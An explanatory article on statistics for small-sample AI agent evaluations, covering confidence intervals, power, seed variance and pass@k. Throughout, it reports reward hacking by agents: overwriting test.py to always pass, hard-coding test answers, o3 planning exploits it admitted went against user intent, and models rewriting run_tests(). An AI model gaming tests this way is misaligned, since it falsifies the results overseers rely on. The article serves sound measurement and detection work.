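# Small-sample evaluation of AI agents and when variance signals misbehavior

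## What an agent evaluation samples and what it is asked to decide

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or search the web, and carries a task through many steps without a person directing each one. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers evaluate agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks scored by a program. The results are a sample, because the tasks represent a larger body of similar work and each attempt is one of many courses the agent could have taken on the same task. These samples tend to be small because specialised tasks are expensive to write. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) lists a set of 75 machine-learning competitions and a mathematics test of 15 problems among the benchmarks in current use. Agents also sometimes get their scores by tampering with the test, so the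 evaluator has to judge from the same few attempts whether the agent can do the work, whether it cheated, and whether it would do the same again.

If a coding agent attempts 20 programming tasks once each and passes 14, a results table would show 70%. The agent could be one that solves about 70% of such tasks, a weaker one that got lucky on these 20, or one that solved ten and passed four more by rigging the tests.

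### Episodes, scores and exploits

An *episode* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish; engineers at Anthropic call it a trial. A *full run* is one episode on every task of a benchmark, so the 14 of 20 came from one full run. A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in an episode or in the training run that produced the agent. Differences between seeds have caused trouble for longer in training than in evaluation.

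Randomness is hard to remove from an agent evaluation, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always pick its most likely next word. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on a full benchmark of 500 software repairs, including runs at temperature 0. Scores still varied between full runs, with standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points, because rounding and the batching of requests differ slightly each time the software runs the model.

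The 70% is a *recorded score*, the score the automatic grader assigns whether or not the agent earned it as intended. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents an environment for studying the gap between recorded and earned scores. Each programming problem is a folder with four files: the problem statement, a template for the solution, a list of test cases, and a script called test.py that runs the solution on those cases. The agent can edit all four. Instead of solving the problem, it can overwrite test.py with a script that always reports success, and a grader that relies on the script will record a pass.

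*Reward hacking* is getting a high score by exploiting the scoring or the setup in this way instead of doing the intended task. The evaluation organisation METR acknowledges in a footnote to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the name is a little loose. The model receives no reward during an evaluation, so the habit presumably comes from training, where high scores did bring reward.

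The *clean success rate* is the share of episodes that solve the task as intended, without an exploit. The *exploit rate* is the probability that an episode on a stated set of tasks contains reward hacking. Suppose someone reads the 20 transcripts and finds that the agent tampered with the test file in four episodes. Three of them passed, and the fourth failed because the tampering was botched. The recorded score is still 14 of 20, but the clean success rate is 11 of 20, or 55%, and the estimated exploit rate is 4 of 20, or 20%. These two rates do not add up to the recorded score because the failed exploit counts toward the exploit rate but not toward the score.

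Gabor and colleagues found cases like this. In some episodes, Claude Code hard-coded the answers to a few test cases and still failed the visible tests. In another, Gemini CLI modified test.py although its solution was correct under the original script. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) classifies such cases by what the agent did, so editing the test file is reward hacking even if the submitted solution is correct. By that rule, the Gemini episode is an exploit.

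A recorded score can also be too low. Gomez used nine problems with defective checkers, some of which reject valid answers. The corrected solve rate therefore subtracts passes that came with a tampered test file and adds correct solutions that the checker had failed. All of this requires a *monitor* (the model, program or person that labels each episode), and monitors also make mistakes.

### What 14 of 20 implies about the true rate

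Suppose none of the 14 passes came from an exploit, and let p be the agent's true success rate, the share it would pass over an unlimited supply of such tasks. If the episodes are independent, the number of passes in n episodes follows the binomial distribution. The probability of exactly k passes is then C(n,k) · pᵏ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k episodes pass. An agent with p = 0.7 has a 19% chance of passing exactly 14 of 20 episodes and a 78% chance of passing between 12 and 16. In the remaining 22% of cases, the same agent would score 55% or less, or 85% or more.

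The *standard error* measures this scatter as the standard deviation of the observed rate over imagined repetitions of the evaluation. For pass/fail data it equals √(p(1−p)/n), which is about 10 percentage points for 14 passes in 20 tasks. Halving it takes four times as many tasks, so 80 tasks bring it to about 5 points and 320 to about 2.6.

A *confidence interval* is the range of true pass rates that could plausibly have produced the observed count. For a 95% interval, Clopper and Pearson's exact method sets the lower limit at 45.7%, because an agent with that true rate would get 14 or more passes only 2.5% of the time. It sets the upper limit at 88.1%, because an agent with that rate would get 14 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The 95% describes the method. Over many evaluations, at least 95% of the intervals built this way contain the true rate.

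Most textbooks teach a quicker formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which treats the binomial distribution as a normal curve. For 14 of 20 it gives 50% to 90%, which is only a few points off. At a true rate of 70% with 20 episodes, the formula's intervals contain the true rate about 95% of the time, but this coverage depends on the particular rate and sample size. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that at a true rate of 50% the coverage is 95.1% with 17 observations and 90.4% with 18. The normal curve ignores the fact that counts move in whole steps, and it also misses the lopsided shape of the binomial distribution near 0% or 100%.

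Exploit rates tend to be near 0% or 100%. At a true rate of 5% and 20 episodes, the textbook confidence interval contains the true rate only 64% of the time. In 36% of samples there are no exploits, so the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of zero width.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, nevertheless recommends the normal formula, with examples of 164 to 5,000 questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept it for benchmarks with thousands of questions but reject it below a few hundred, and the evidence on small samples favours their view. *Wilson's interval*, which computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one, is about as easy to calculate and far steadier. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared the methods on pass/fail data with 15 observations. Textbook 95% intervals, with the usual small-sample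 correction, contained the true rate 72% of the time in the main comparison and 86% on data from real evaluations. Wilson's contained it 96% of the time in both. Twenty episodes are still too few to be informative with any of these methods. For 14 passes in 20 episodes, Wilson's interval runs from 48% to 85%, slightly narrower than the exact interval, which Brown and colleagues consider needlessly wide for most purposes.

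### Two ways to decide wrongly

Evaluations usually inform a decision. Suppose a company will adopt the agent only if it solves more than half of such tasks. The company could adopt an agent that is no better than 50% (a false positive) or reject one that is better (a false negative). An agent with a true rate of exactly 50% passes 14 or more of 20 tasks 5.8% of the time, and 15 or more 2.1% of the time. To keep false positives under the customary 5%, the company must require at least 15 passes, so the agent with 14 is one short.

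This rule often rejects good agents. One with a true pass rate of 70% reaches 15 passes only 42% of the time. That 42% is the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. With 100 tasks, the company could require 59 passes, still keep false positives under 5%, and detect the 70% agent more than 99% of the time. For an agent whose true rate is 55%, the same test has a power of only about 24%. A failure to find a difference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how large a difference the evaluation could have detected.

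### Which tasks the 70% refers to

The interval from 46% to 88% estimates the pass rate on tasks like these 20. It assumes, as Miller states explicitly, that the tasks are random draws from a large, unseen population of possible tasks. Under that assumption, the interval remains valid even if some tasks are harder than others, since each draw has the same overall chance of ending in a pass. But it can be too narrow if the tasks come in related groups. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error.

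An evaluator might instead care only about the 20 tasks themselves. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set of tasks *benchmark accuracy* and accuracy over the wider population of tasks *generalized accuracy*.

The difference matters because very different agents can score 14 out of 20. A steady agent might pass the same 14 tasks every time and fail the other six, while an erratic one might have a 70% chance of passing each task. The uncertainty about their success rate on new tasks is the same, 46% to 88%. On these 20 tasks, though, the steady agent would score 14 again, while the erratic agent could easily score 12 or 16. Miller's formula for the variance of the average separates the two sources of variance: (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n, where x is the agent's success probability on a task and σ² is the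 variance of a single episode around it. The steady agent's variance is all in the first term and the erratic agent's is all in the second, but a single full run shows only the sum of the two terms.

Real agents lie in between. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent averaged 63.5% over ten full runs on the same 500 tasks. The binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.2 points for that score, but the standard deviation across the runs was only 1.1 points. The formula includes variation from which tasks the benchmark happens to contain, and the tasks were the same in all ten runs. So roughly a quarter of the binomial variance came from the agent behaving differently on the same task.

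### Capability, exploitation and instability

A single recorded score mixes three properties, and each needs a different kind of sample. Capability is the clean success rate over the relevant population of tasks. It is an average of common events, so estimating it takes fairly few tasks. About 80 independent tasks are enough to estimate a rate near 70% to within 10 points either way.

Exploitation is usually rarer, and rarer events take more episodes to estimate with the same relative precision. The standard error as a fraction of the rate p is √((1−p)/(np)), where n is the number of episodes. With 20 episodes, that is 15% of the rate when p is 70%, and more than twice the rate when p is 1%. An agent that exploits the test in 1% of episodes will show no exploitation in 82% of 20-episode samples, and estimating its rate to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 episodes. Averaging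 can hide such behaviour even in a large sample. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excludes safety from its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic in the other 1% would still average well.

Exploit rates depend so heavily on the tasks that a rate is close to meaningless unless the tasks are specified. METR found exploitation in 0.7% of episodes with OpenAI's o3 on one large task collection, and in every episode on one task from another collection. Gomez measured a rate of 23.6% across eight models on the nine defective problems, with rates on individual problems ranging from 2.5% to 77.5%.

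METR gave o3 the same task 20 times, describing it as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. In 14 of the 20 attempts, the model's first response contained a plan to reward-hack, which matches the numbers in the running example. The interval is again 46% to 88%, but here it applies to repeated attempts at one task with one prompt, and more attempts would provide no information about other tasks.

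Measuring instability, the tendency to get different results on the same task, requires running each task more than once. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by taking each task's observed pass rate p̂, computing (2p̂ − 1)², and averaging over tasks. The steady agent scores 1. The erratic agent should score 0.16, but with one episode per task every p̂ is either 0 or 1, so any agent appears perfectly consistent. With five episodes per task, the erratic agent would still score about 0.33 on average, so running only a few episodes per task makes unstable agents look more consistent than they are.

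One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% all five times. The agent is therefore much more useful to someone who can check the results and retry than to someone who needs it to work the first time.

Of these three properties, only exploitation counts here as *misbehavior*, with or without intent. Maia Hamin and Benjamin Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, define cheating by its effect on the measurement. A model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator implemented it. NIST adds in a companion page that the evaluator's intent is what matters for validity, whatever the model did or should have understood. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*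 (2026) likewise applies the label without implying deception, and notes that models often described their cheating as allowed, possibly from genuine misunderstanding.

Intent can still help predict what an agent will do outside the test. When METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its exploit plans followed the user's intention, the model answered no every time. But a pass from an overwritten test file is not evidence of skill, whatever the model understood, and an evaluator can count such passes without settling that question.

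Instability alone is a reliability problem. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) measures it with error-incoherence, the share of a model's total error that comes from variation around its own average behaviour. The scale runs from 0, where every error is repeated, to 1, where every error is inconsistent. Neither end indicates cheating. An erratic agent may be trying honestly each time and failing haphazardly, while o3 was as consistent as an agent can be on the task it exploited in every episode.

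## What reinforcement learning found about random seeds

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error, making actions more likely when they earn a numerical reward. Researchers in this field ran into the problem of small samples while working with simulated robots and video games, years before they had language-model agents. Training starts from random network weights and the agent explores at random, so two runs with the same code and settings but different random seeds can produce agents of very different quality. Papers still compared algorithms on a handful of runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) listed seven papers that had used between two and nine runs per algorithm. Two of the seven had reported only their best runs.

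### Ten identical trainings split in two

In their best-known experiment, Henderson and colleagues trained an agent ten times to control HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. All ten runs used TRPO, a standard algorithm of the time, and differed only in the random seed. The researchers split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. A t-test, which compares the gap between two averages with the scatter inside the groups, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if there is no real difference. A researcher who labeled the two groups as different algorithms could have published one as an improvement on the other.

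The two numbers cannot come from a single test. With five runs per group, a t of −9.09 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00002, not 0.0016. The caption describes an average t-test across all of training, so both numbers are apparently averages over many points on the curves, and an average of p-values is not a p-value.

How the researchers chose the split also matters. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If someone looks at the results first and puts the five best runs in one group, almost any ten runs will seem to come from two different algorithms. For normally distributed scores, this typically gives a t of about 4.2 and a p-value of about 0.003. The supplement says that the division was random. In that case, even the most lopsided split had a probability of 1 in 126 (0.8%), so the result cannot have been as improbable as its p-value of 0.0016 suggests. Henderson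 and colleagues also made such splits for two algorithms in two environments, which gave them four chances to find a striking one for the main text.

The experiment therefore proves that identical training runs can differ enough to mislead, but one split cannot show how often they do. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer measured the frequency in *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018). They took 42 runs of one algorithm on HalfCheetah, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test found a difference between the groups. Any such difference was a false positive, because every run used the same algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test, which allows the groups to have unequal variance, gave false positives slightly more often than the intended 5%. A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs to estimate how much their average could vary, gave them about 10% of the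 time. False positives with five seeds are thus less common than the earlier split suggests, but five seeds are much less reliable for detecting real differences.

### How many seeds a comparison needs

Colas and colleagues treat the number of seeds as a question of power. Let N be the number of runs per algorithm, s₁ and s₂ the standard deviations of the final scores, and ε the difference the researcher wants to be able to detect. Welch's test divides the observed difference by its standard error, √((s₁² + s₂²)/N), and declares a difference if the result exceeds a threshold t_α. If the true difference is ε, the test statistic centres on t_ε = ε / √((s₁² + s₂²)/N) instead of on zero. The probability of missing the difference is then

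β = F(t_α − t_ε),

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the t-distribution, and the power is 1 − β. More seeds raise t_ε in proportion to √N and slightly lower the threshold.

Their worked example compares two variants of an algorithm called DDPG on HalfCheetah. A pilot study with five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, with standard deviations of 1,341 and 990. The standard error of the difference is about 745, so if the true difference equals the observed 1,382, it is about 1.85 standard errors. A one-sided test at the 5% level requires about 1.88, so it would miss a true difference of this size 51% of the time. With ten runs of each variant it would miss 19% of the time, which meets the common target of at most 20% (80% power). A two-sided test, which allows for either variant being better, would still miss about 30% of the time with ten runs of each and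 would need 13 to reach the target.

The pilot study is the weak point because the formula needs standard deviations, and five runs estimate them poorly. About one time in six, a five-run estimate is at least 40% too low. Colas and colleagues worked through a case in which both estimates are 40% too low and the true difference is 0.9 standard deviations. The formula then gives 7 runs per algorithm when 17 are needed, and an experiment with 7 would miss the difference more than half the time. The t-test also assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, but the HalfCheetah scores seemed to have two peaks.

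They advise running at least 20 seeds per algorithm in the pilot, then more in the experiment than the formula prescribes. In their own example, the pilot would be twice the size of the experiment it was meant to plan. They prefer Welch's test to the bootstrap, which they would not use with fewer than 20 runs, and they recommend a significance level stricter than 5%. In practice, this means running at least 20 seeds for any comparison without a reliable earlier estimate of the scatter, and few laboratories have done so.

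### Variation within one trained agent

A seed can also matter after training has ended. Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and recorded each trained agent's final scores in 100 games. Researchers often make Atari games less predictable by repeating some of the agent's actions at random. Clary and colleagues left this out, and the scores still varied widely.

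On Breakout, agents trained with one algorithm averaged 209.3 points, with a standard error of only 3.2 because they played so many games. Scores in single games spanned nearly the whole range possible on the first level. If the standard error was calculated from all 1,000 games, their standard deviation was about 100 points. On Q*bert, the scores of individual agents trained with another algorithm formed two clusters. The overall average of 2,425 fell between the clusters, so it was one of the scores the agents were least likely to get.

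The source of the variation differed from game to game. The Space Invaders scores had two peaks only when Clary and colleagues pooled all ten agents. In another case, the ten agents had nearly the same distribution of scores, and someone who sampled a few episodes from each could have mistaken ordinary variation between episodes for a difference between seeds.

### Training seeds and evaluation episodes

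These experiments involve two levels of replication. Training again with a new seed produces another agent, while running another episode produces another result from the same agent. Suppose a researcher trains S agents with the same method and runs E episodes with each. The variance of the overall average is

σ_T²/S + σ_E²/(S·E),

where σ_T² is the variance of the true success rate between trained agents and σ_E² is the average variance of a single episode. It has the same form as Miller's formula for tasks, with trained agents in place of tasks. More episodes per agent shrink only the second term.

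Suppose a method produces agents that solve 70% of tasks on average, with a standard deviation between agents (σ_T) of 10 percentage points. A researcher trains one agent and runs 1,000 episodes. The standard error from the episodes is about 1.4 points, which gives an interval of about ±3 points. That interval is correct for this agent, but as an estimate of the method's average, the same result has a standard error of 10.1 points, and running a million episodes would only reduce it to 10.0. Training ten agents and running 20 episodes on each would take a fifth as many episodes and give a standard error of 4.5 points. It would also let the researcher estimate σ_T, which is impossible with one agent.

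Whether an evaluation needs many episodes or many trained agents depends on the claim. A company deciding whether to use a released agent needs many episodes from that agent, because that is the one it will run. A laboratory claiming that a change to its training reduces reward hacking needs several agents trained with the change and several trained without it, because a difference between just two agents may be due to their random seeds.

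### Summaries for a handful of runs

By 2021, training on large benchmarks required so much compute that most groups could not run 20 seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, accepted that researchers would continue to use 3 to 10 runs and looked for ways to learn more from them. Their main case study was Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games on which an agent trains for only two to three hours of play per game. Each score is rescaled so that random play gets 0 and an average human gets 1. Most published results on the benchmark used three or five runs.

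Agarwal and colleagues trained five published algorithms 100 times each on all 26 games, then drew small sets of runs from this pool to see what a typical paper might have reported. The usual summary, the median score across games, varied so much that a reasonably precise estimate took 50 to 100 runs. They also artificially raised one algorithm's scores and found that detecting the improvement with the median took 25 runs for a 25% increase and 100 runs for a 10% increase.

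The median wastes data because it depends almost entirely on how the games rank by score. An algorithm could score zero on nearly half the games without changing its median. The mean uses every score, but a single game can largely determine it. On a related benchmark of 55 Atari games, two algorithms scored more than 50 times the human level on James Bond, which alone adds about 0.9 to the mean. As a compromise, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the *interquartile mean*, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With five runs on 26 games, that leaves 65 of 130 scores. The interquartile mean gave much narrower confidence intervals than the median and detected the same improvements with far fewer runs.

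They calculate the intervals with a *stratified bootstrap*. They draw N runs with replacement from the N available for each game, calculate the interquartile mean of the new set, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling within each game keeps every game in every set, and pooling the games provides far more scores than were available to the single-task bootstrap that Colas and colleagues warned against. The intervals were reliable with about ten runs or more, but too narrow with three.

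A single number also hides where an algorithm does well, so Agarwal and colleagues add a *performance profile*. For each score τ, the profile gives the share of all runs that scored above τ:

F̂(τ) = (1/MN) · Σₘ Σₙ 1[xₘₙ > τ],

where M is the number of tasks, N the number of runs on each, xₘₙ the score of run n on task m, and the bracketed term is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If one algorithm's curve is above another's everywhere, it is better at every level of performance. More often the curves cross, and the ranking depends on which part of the range matters. Applied to published results, these tools left many claimed improvements in doubt. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, a number of them had only a 50% to 70% chance of beating the older algorithm on a randomly chosen game.

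### What trimming removes

The interquartile mean is stable because extreme scores cannot move it much. The result is the same whether the highest score was twice the human level or a thousand times that level. This is a serious drawback for an evaluator looking for exploits, because an agent that rigs the scoring in a few runs may get implausibly high scores in those runs, and the trimming discards them.

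Trimming greatly distorts pass/fail data. In the running example of 14 passes in 20 episodes, it removes five failures and five passes, leaving nine passes and one failure, so the success rate rises from 70% to 90%. If four of the 20 episodes contain an exploit, applying the same formula to the exploit labels discards all four and gives an exploit rate of zero, as it would for any observed rate up to 25%. Agarwal and colleagues designed the measure to compare algorithms on continuous scores, each already an average over 100 episodes. It works well for that purpose, but an exploit rate should be calculated from all the episodes.

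Performance profiles include extreme scores, but one odd run among 130 moves the curve by less than a percentage point and is easy to overlook. Agarwal and colleagues also urge researchers to publish the score of every run, which lets others look for outliers and treat them as evidence.

Some exploits do not stand out in the scores. In Swimmer, another environment that Henderson and colleagues tested, a simulated swimmer can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The algorithms they compared averaged between 31 and 214, so 130 looks respectable, and the learning curve rises as if the agent were learning to swim. Only the video replays showed that it wasn't swimming. They recommend showing the learned behaviour alongside the returns, which is at least as useful for detecting reward hacking as anything they wrote about seeds.

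### What later practice kept

Researchers adopted the summary tools sooner than they adopted large numbers of seeds. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) already used the interquartile mean, stratified bootstrap intervals and performance profiles. When reinforcement learning moved to language models, the compute needed for a training run rose again. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) cites Agarwal and colleagues on the high variance of training, and uses three independent runs to set an error margin of ±0.02 on the pass rate that a training recipe eventually reaches. Many of its comparisons took 16,000 GPU-hours per run, so 20 seeds were never realistic. But with only three runs, even if results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the observed one.

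Three seeds are now common, and some studies still use one. *DyJR* (2026) reports three runs per method and calls them a limited estimate of training variability. *Learn from the Gap* (2026) ran its main experiments once because of the cost. Three can be enough when the effect is large. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), a new method beat the old one by 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points on three seeds, while each method's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points. The 95% interval for the gain runs from 1.6 to 4.7 points.

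*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) estimated the variation between seeds by training small language models in 84 configurations, with only two seeds each. Two runs give a very poor estimate of the variation in one configuration, but the average gap over 84 pairs gives a solid one. For normally distributed noise, the expected gap between two runs is 2σ/√π, or about 1.13 standard deviations. The average gap was 0.90 points, which gives a standard deviation of 0.80 points per run. The method assumes that all configurations are about equally noisy. At this noise level, detecting a one-point gain with 80% power would take about 12 seeds per method.

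These spreads are small compared with those on HalfCheetah, where the standard deviation in the pilot study was 20% to 38% of the average score. A likely reason is that the language-model runs all start from the same pretrained model instead of random weights. On small benchmarks, evaluation noise can exceed the differences between trainings. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) compared three nearly identical trainings of a coding agent, whose scores differed by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks of 50 to 127 tasks, and attributed most of the difference to episode sampling.

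Reward hacking can vary between runs even when accuracy is stable. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 reinforcement learning runs in which language models solved programming problems that contained a loophole. In the main environment, the prompt told the model that a function called run_tests() would check its solution but did not show the function, so the model could write its own version that passed anything. The researchers defined the onset of reward hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled solutions contained a hack. The onset varied between runs with identical settings.

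Deng and colleagues measured that variation by, in effect, repeating the HalfCheetah experiment without choosing the split. They trained a model ten times with each of eight recipes, divided each set of ten runs at random into two groups of five, and repeated the division 100 times. The median onset of widespread hacking in one group differed from the median in the other by 23.5% on average. The difference was zero for one recipe, presumably because none of its runs reached the threshold, in which case the procedure records the last step for every run. For the other seven, it ranged from 9% to 45%. A laboratory that trains once and sees no widespread hacking by a certain step therefore has weak grounds for expecting the same from its next run, even if it changes only the seed.

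## How many runs it takes to compare two agents

A laboratory comparing two finished agents does not have to retrain them, but it still has to allow for variation between full runs. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software repairs. Each task gives the agent a reported problem from a real software project and uses automated tests to check its repair. They combined three language models, two scaffolds (the programs that give a model its tools and return the results) and two temperature settings into 12 configurations. They ran each configuration on the full benchmark ten times, for a total of 60,000 episodes.

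The best of the ten runs beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. That range would widen with more runs, so the standard deviation is a better measure of spread. Its median across configurations was 1.5 points. With that standard deviation, two single runs of the same agent differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of about 2 points from single runs.

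Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation between runs. The standard deviation rose in four of the six pairings of model and scaffold and stayed the same in the other two, although ten runs are too few to show that the increases were real. The change also lowered one agent's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

Episodes on the same task diverged early. For one agent, the median first difference came at the 5th token (a word or piece of a word) at temperature 1.0 and at the 56th at temperature 0. Everything the model writes becomes part of the input for its next step, so a small difference can grow. In one pair of episodes at temperature 0, the first 93 tokens were identical and the next few differed only in phrasing. One episode then searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

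### From scatter to a number of runs

Suppose two agents get n full runs each, their scores scatter with standard deviation σ, and the evaluator wants to detect a true difference of δ. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is σ√(2/n). A two-sided test at the 5% level declares a difference when the observed gap exceeds z₁ = 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, the true gap has to lie another z₂ = 0.84 standard errors above that threshold, because a normal variable lands above a point 0.84 standard deviations below its mean 80% of the time. So δ must be at least (z₁ + z₂)σ√(2/n), which gives

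n = 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ².

With σ = 1.5 points and δ = 2 points, n is 2 × 7.85 × 2.25/4 = 8.8, or nine full runs per agent. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the number, to 36. On this benchmark, that is 36,000 episodes for the two agents together. Bjarnason and colleagues give the results for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed:

| True gain | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
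|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

This is the same kind of power calculation as for training seeds, with full runs in place of trained agents, and it treats σ as known. σ can't be estimated from a single run, so the entry of one run only works with a good estimate from elsewhere. If σ has to be estimated from the runs being compared, the entry of nine runs becomes ten. The choice of δ matters more. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) advises setting δ before any results are in, to the smallest difference that would change the decision. Using the observed difference instead is circular, because a difference that is large by chance then makes the experiment look well powered.

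### What repeated runs cannot cure

The σ in this formula comes from repeating the same 500 tasks. Nine runs can therefore show that one agent is better on those tasks, but another set of 500 might favour the other agent. To estimate success on new tasks, the evaluator has to count the variation between tasks as well. With T tasks and m episodes on each, the variance of the average score is

σ_B²/T + σ_W²/(Tm),

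where σ_B² is the variance of the agent's success probability between tasks and σ_W² is the average variance of a single episode within a task. This extends Miller's formula from one episode per task to m. More repeats shrink only the second term.

Suppose an agent solves half of all tasks, with σ_B² = 0.15 and σ_W² = 0.10, and the benchmark has 100 tasks. One episode per task gives a standard error of 5.0 points. Five episodes per task reduce it only to 4.1, and no number of repeats can bring it below 3.9. Spreading the same 500 episodes over 500 different tasks reduces it to 2.2. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 tasks, the σ_B² term drops out, and five episodes per task reduce the standard error from 3.2 points to 1.4.

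The *within-task correlation* is the share of outcome variance that lies between tasks:

ρ = σ_B²/(σ_B² + σ_W²).

It is 0.6 in this example. An evaluator who treats all Tm episodes as independent will calculate a variance of (σ_B² + σ_W²)/(Tm). Dividing the correct variance by this one gives (mσ_B² + σ_W²)/(σ_B² + σ_W²), which simplifies to

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The *design effect* is the factor by which correlation between episodes inflates the variance of an average. With five episodes on each of 100 tasks and a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between episodes of the same task, it is 3.4, so the 500 episodes provide as much information about new tasks as 147 independent ones.

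In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated ρ for 16 language models on 99 recent programming problems, with five attempts at each problem. The estimates ranged from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.74, which makes the design effect about 4. Intervals calculated from the pooled attempts were about half as wide as they should have been for new problems and about twice as wide as necessary for the 99 problems themselves. Repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of 1/ρ at most. Compared with one attempt per problem, even unlimited attempts would therefore narrow the correct interval for new problems by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. Repetition had little variation to average out because the models passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

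These models wrote each solution in one go, at the fairly low temperature of 0.3, and agents seem somewhat less consistent. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), for example, a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them, always solved 10, and had mixed results on 35. Variation within tasks made up 34% of the total, so ρ was about 0.66. The scores and standard deviations that Bjarnason and colleagues report imply a ρ of about 0.74 for their agent that averaged 63.5%, and about 0.5 for the one that averaged 34.4%. For the second agent, ten full runs instead of one reduce the standard error from 1.5 points to 0.5 on the same tasks, but only from 2.1 to 1.6 on new tasks.

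Lowering the temperature does not solve the problem, even where it makes the agent more consistent. In Miller's example, a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 the model always gives the likelier answer, so its chance of being correct on each question becomes 0 or 1. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions, which repeated attempts cannot reduce, rises from 1/12 to 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, observed a similar trade-off on a code-understanding benchmark. As the temperature fell from 0.8 to 0.2, the main source of noise shifted from repeated attempts to the choice of questions, while the total stayed about the same.

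### What the gap between pass@k and pass^k measures

Repeated episodes do reveal how stable an agent is. Two measures summarise this. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed, both averaged over tasks. If an agent solved a task in c of m episodes, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k) and pass^k = C(c, k)/C(m, k),

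where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes from m. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

The steady agent from the first example, which always solves the same 14 of 20 tasks, has a pass@5 and a pass^5 of 70%. The erratic agent, with a 70% chance on every task, has a pass@5 of 99.8% and a pass^5 of 17%. For k = 2, the gap between the two measures is the average of 2p(1−p) over tasks, where p is the success probability on a task. This is exactly twice the within-task variance σ_W², so the gap contains the same information as the second term of the variance formula but is easier for a user to interpret. The gap widens as k grows, so it is only comparable between agents at the same k. An agent that reliably fails also has a small gap.

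In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, the agent that averaged 34.4% had a gap of 37 points at k = 5. A stronger agent, which ran the model Devstral-2 in a minimal scaffold, averaged 63.5% and had a gap of 27 points, from 49.1% to 76.2%. In the other scaffold, Devstral-2 gained more from retrying than any other configuration. Its pass@5 at temperature 0 was 24.9 points above its average score. Stability therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

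### Comparing agents task by task

Two agents tend to find the same tasks hard. If a benchmark happens to contain many easy tasks, both scores rise, and the difference between them changes much less. A *paired comparison* therefore subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each task and analyses the differences. An unpaired comparison treats the two scores as if they came from unrelated sets of tasks, so it counts the chance variation in task selection twice.

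If both agents have the same σ_B² and σ_W², and their success probabilities have a correlation of r across tasks, the variance of the average difference is

(ω² + 2σ_W²/m)/T, with ω² = 2σ_B²(1 − r).

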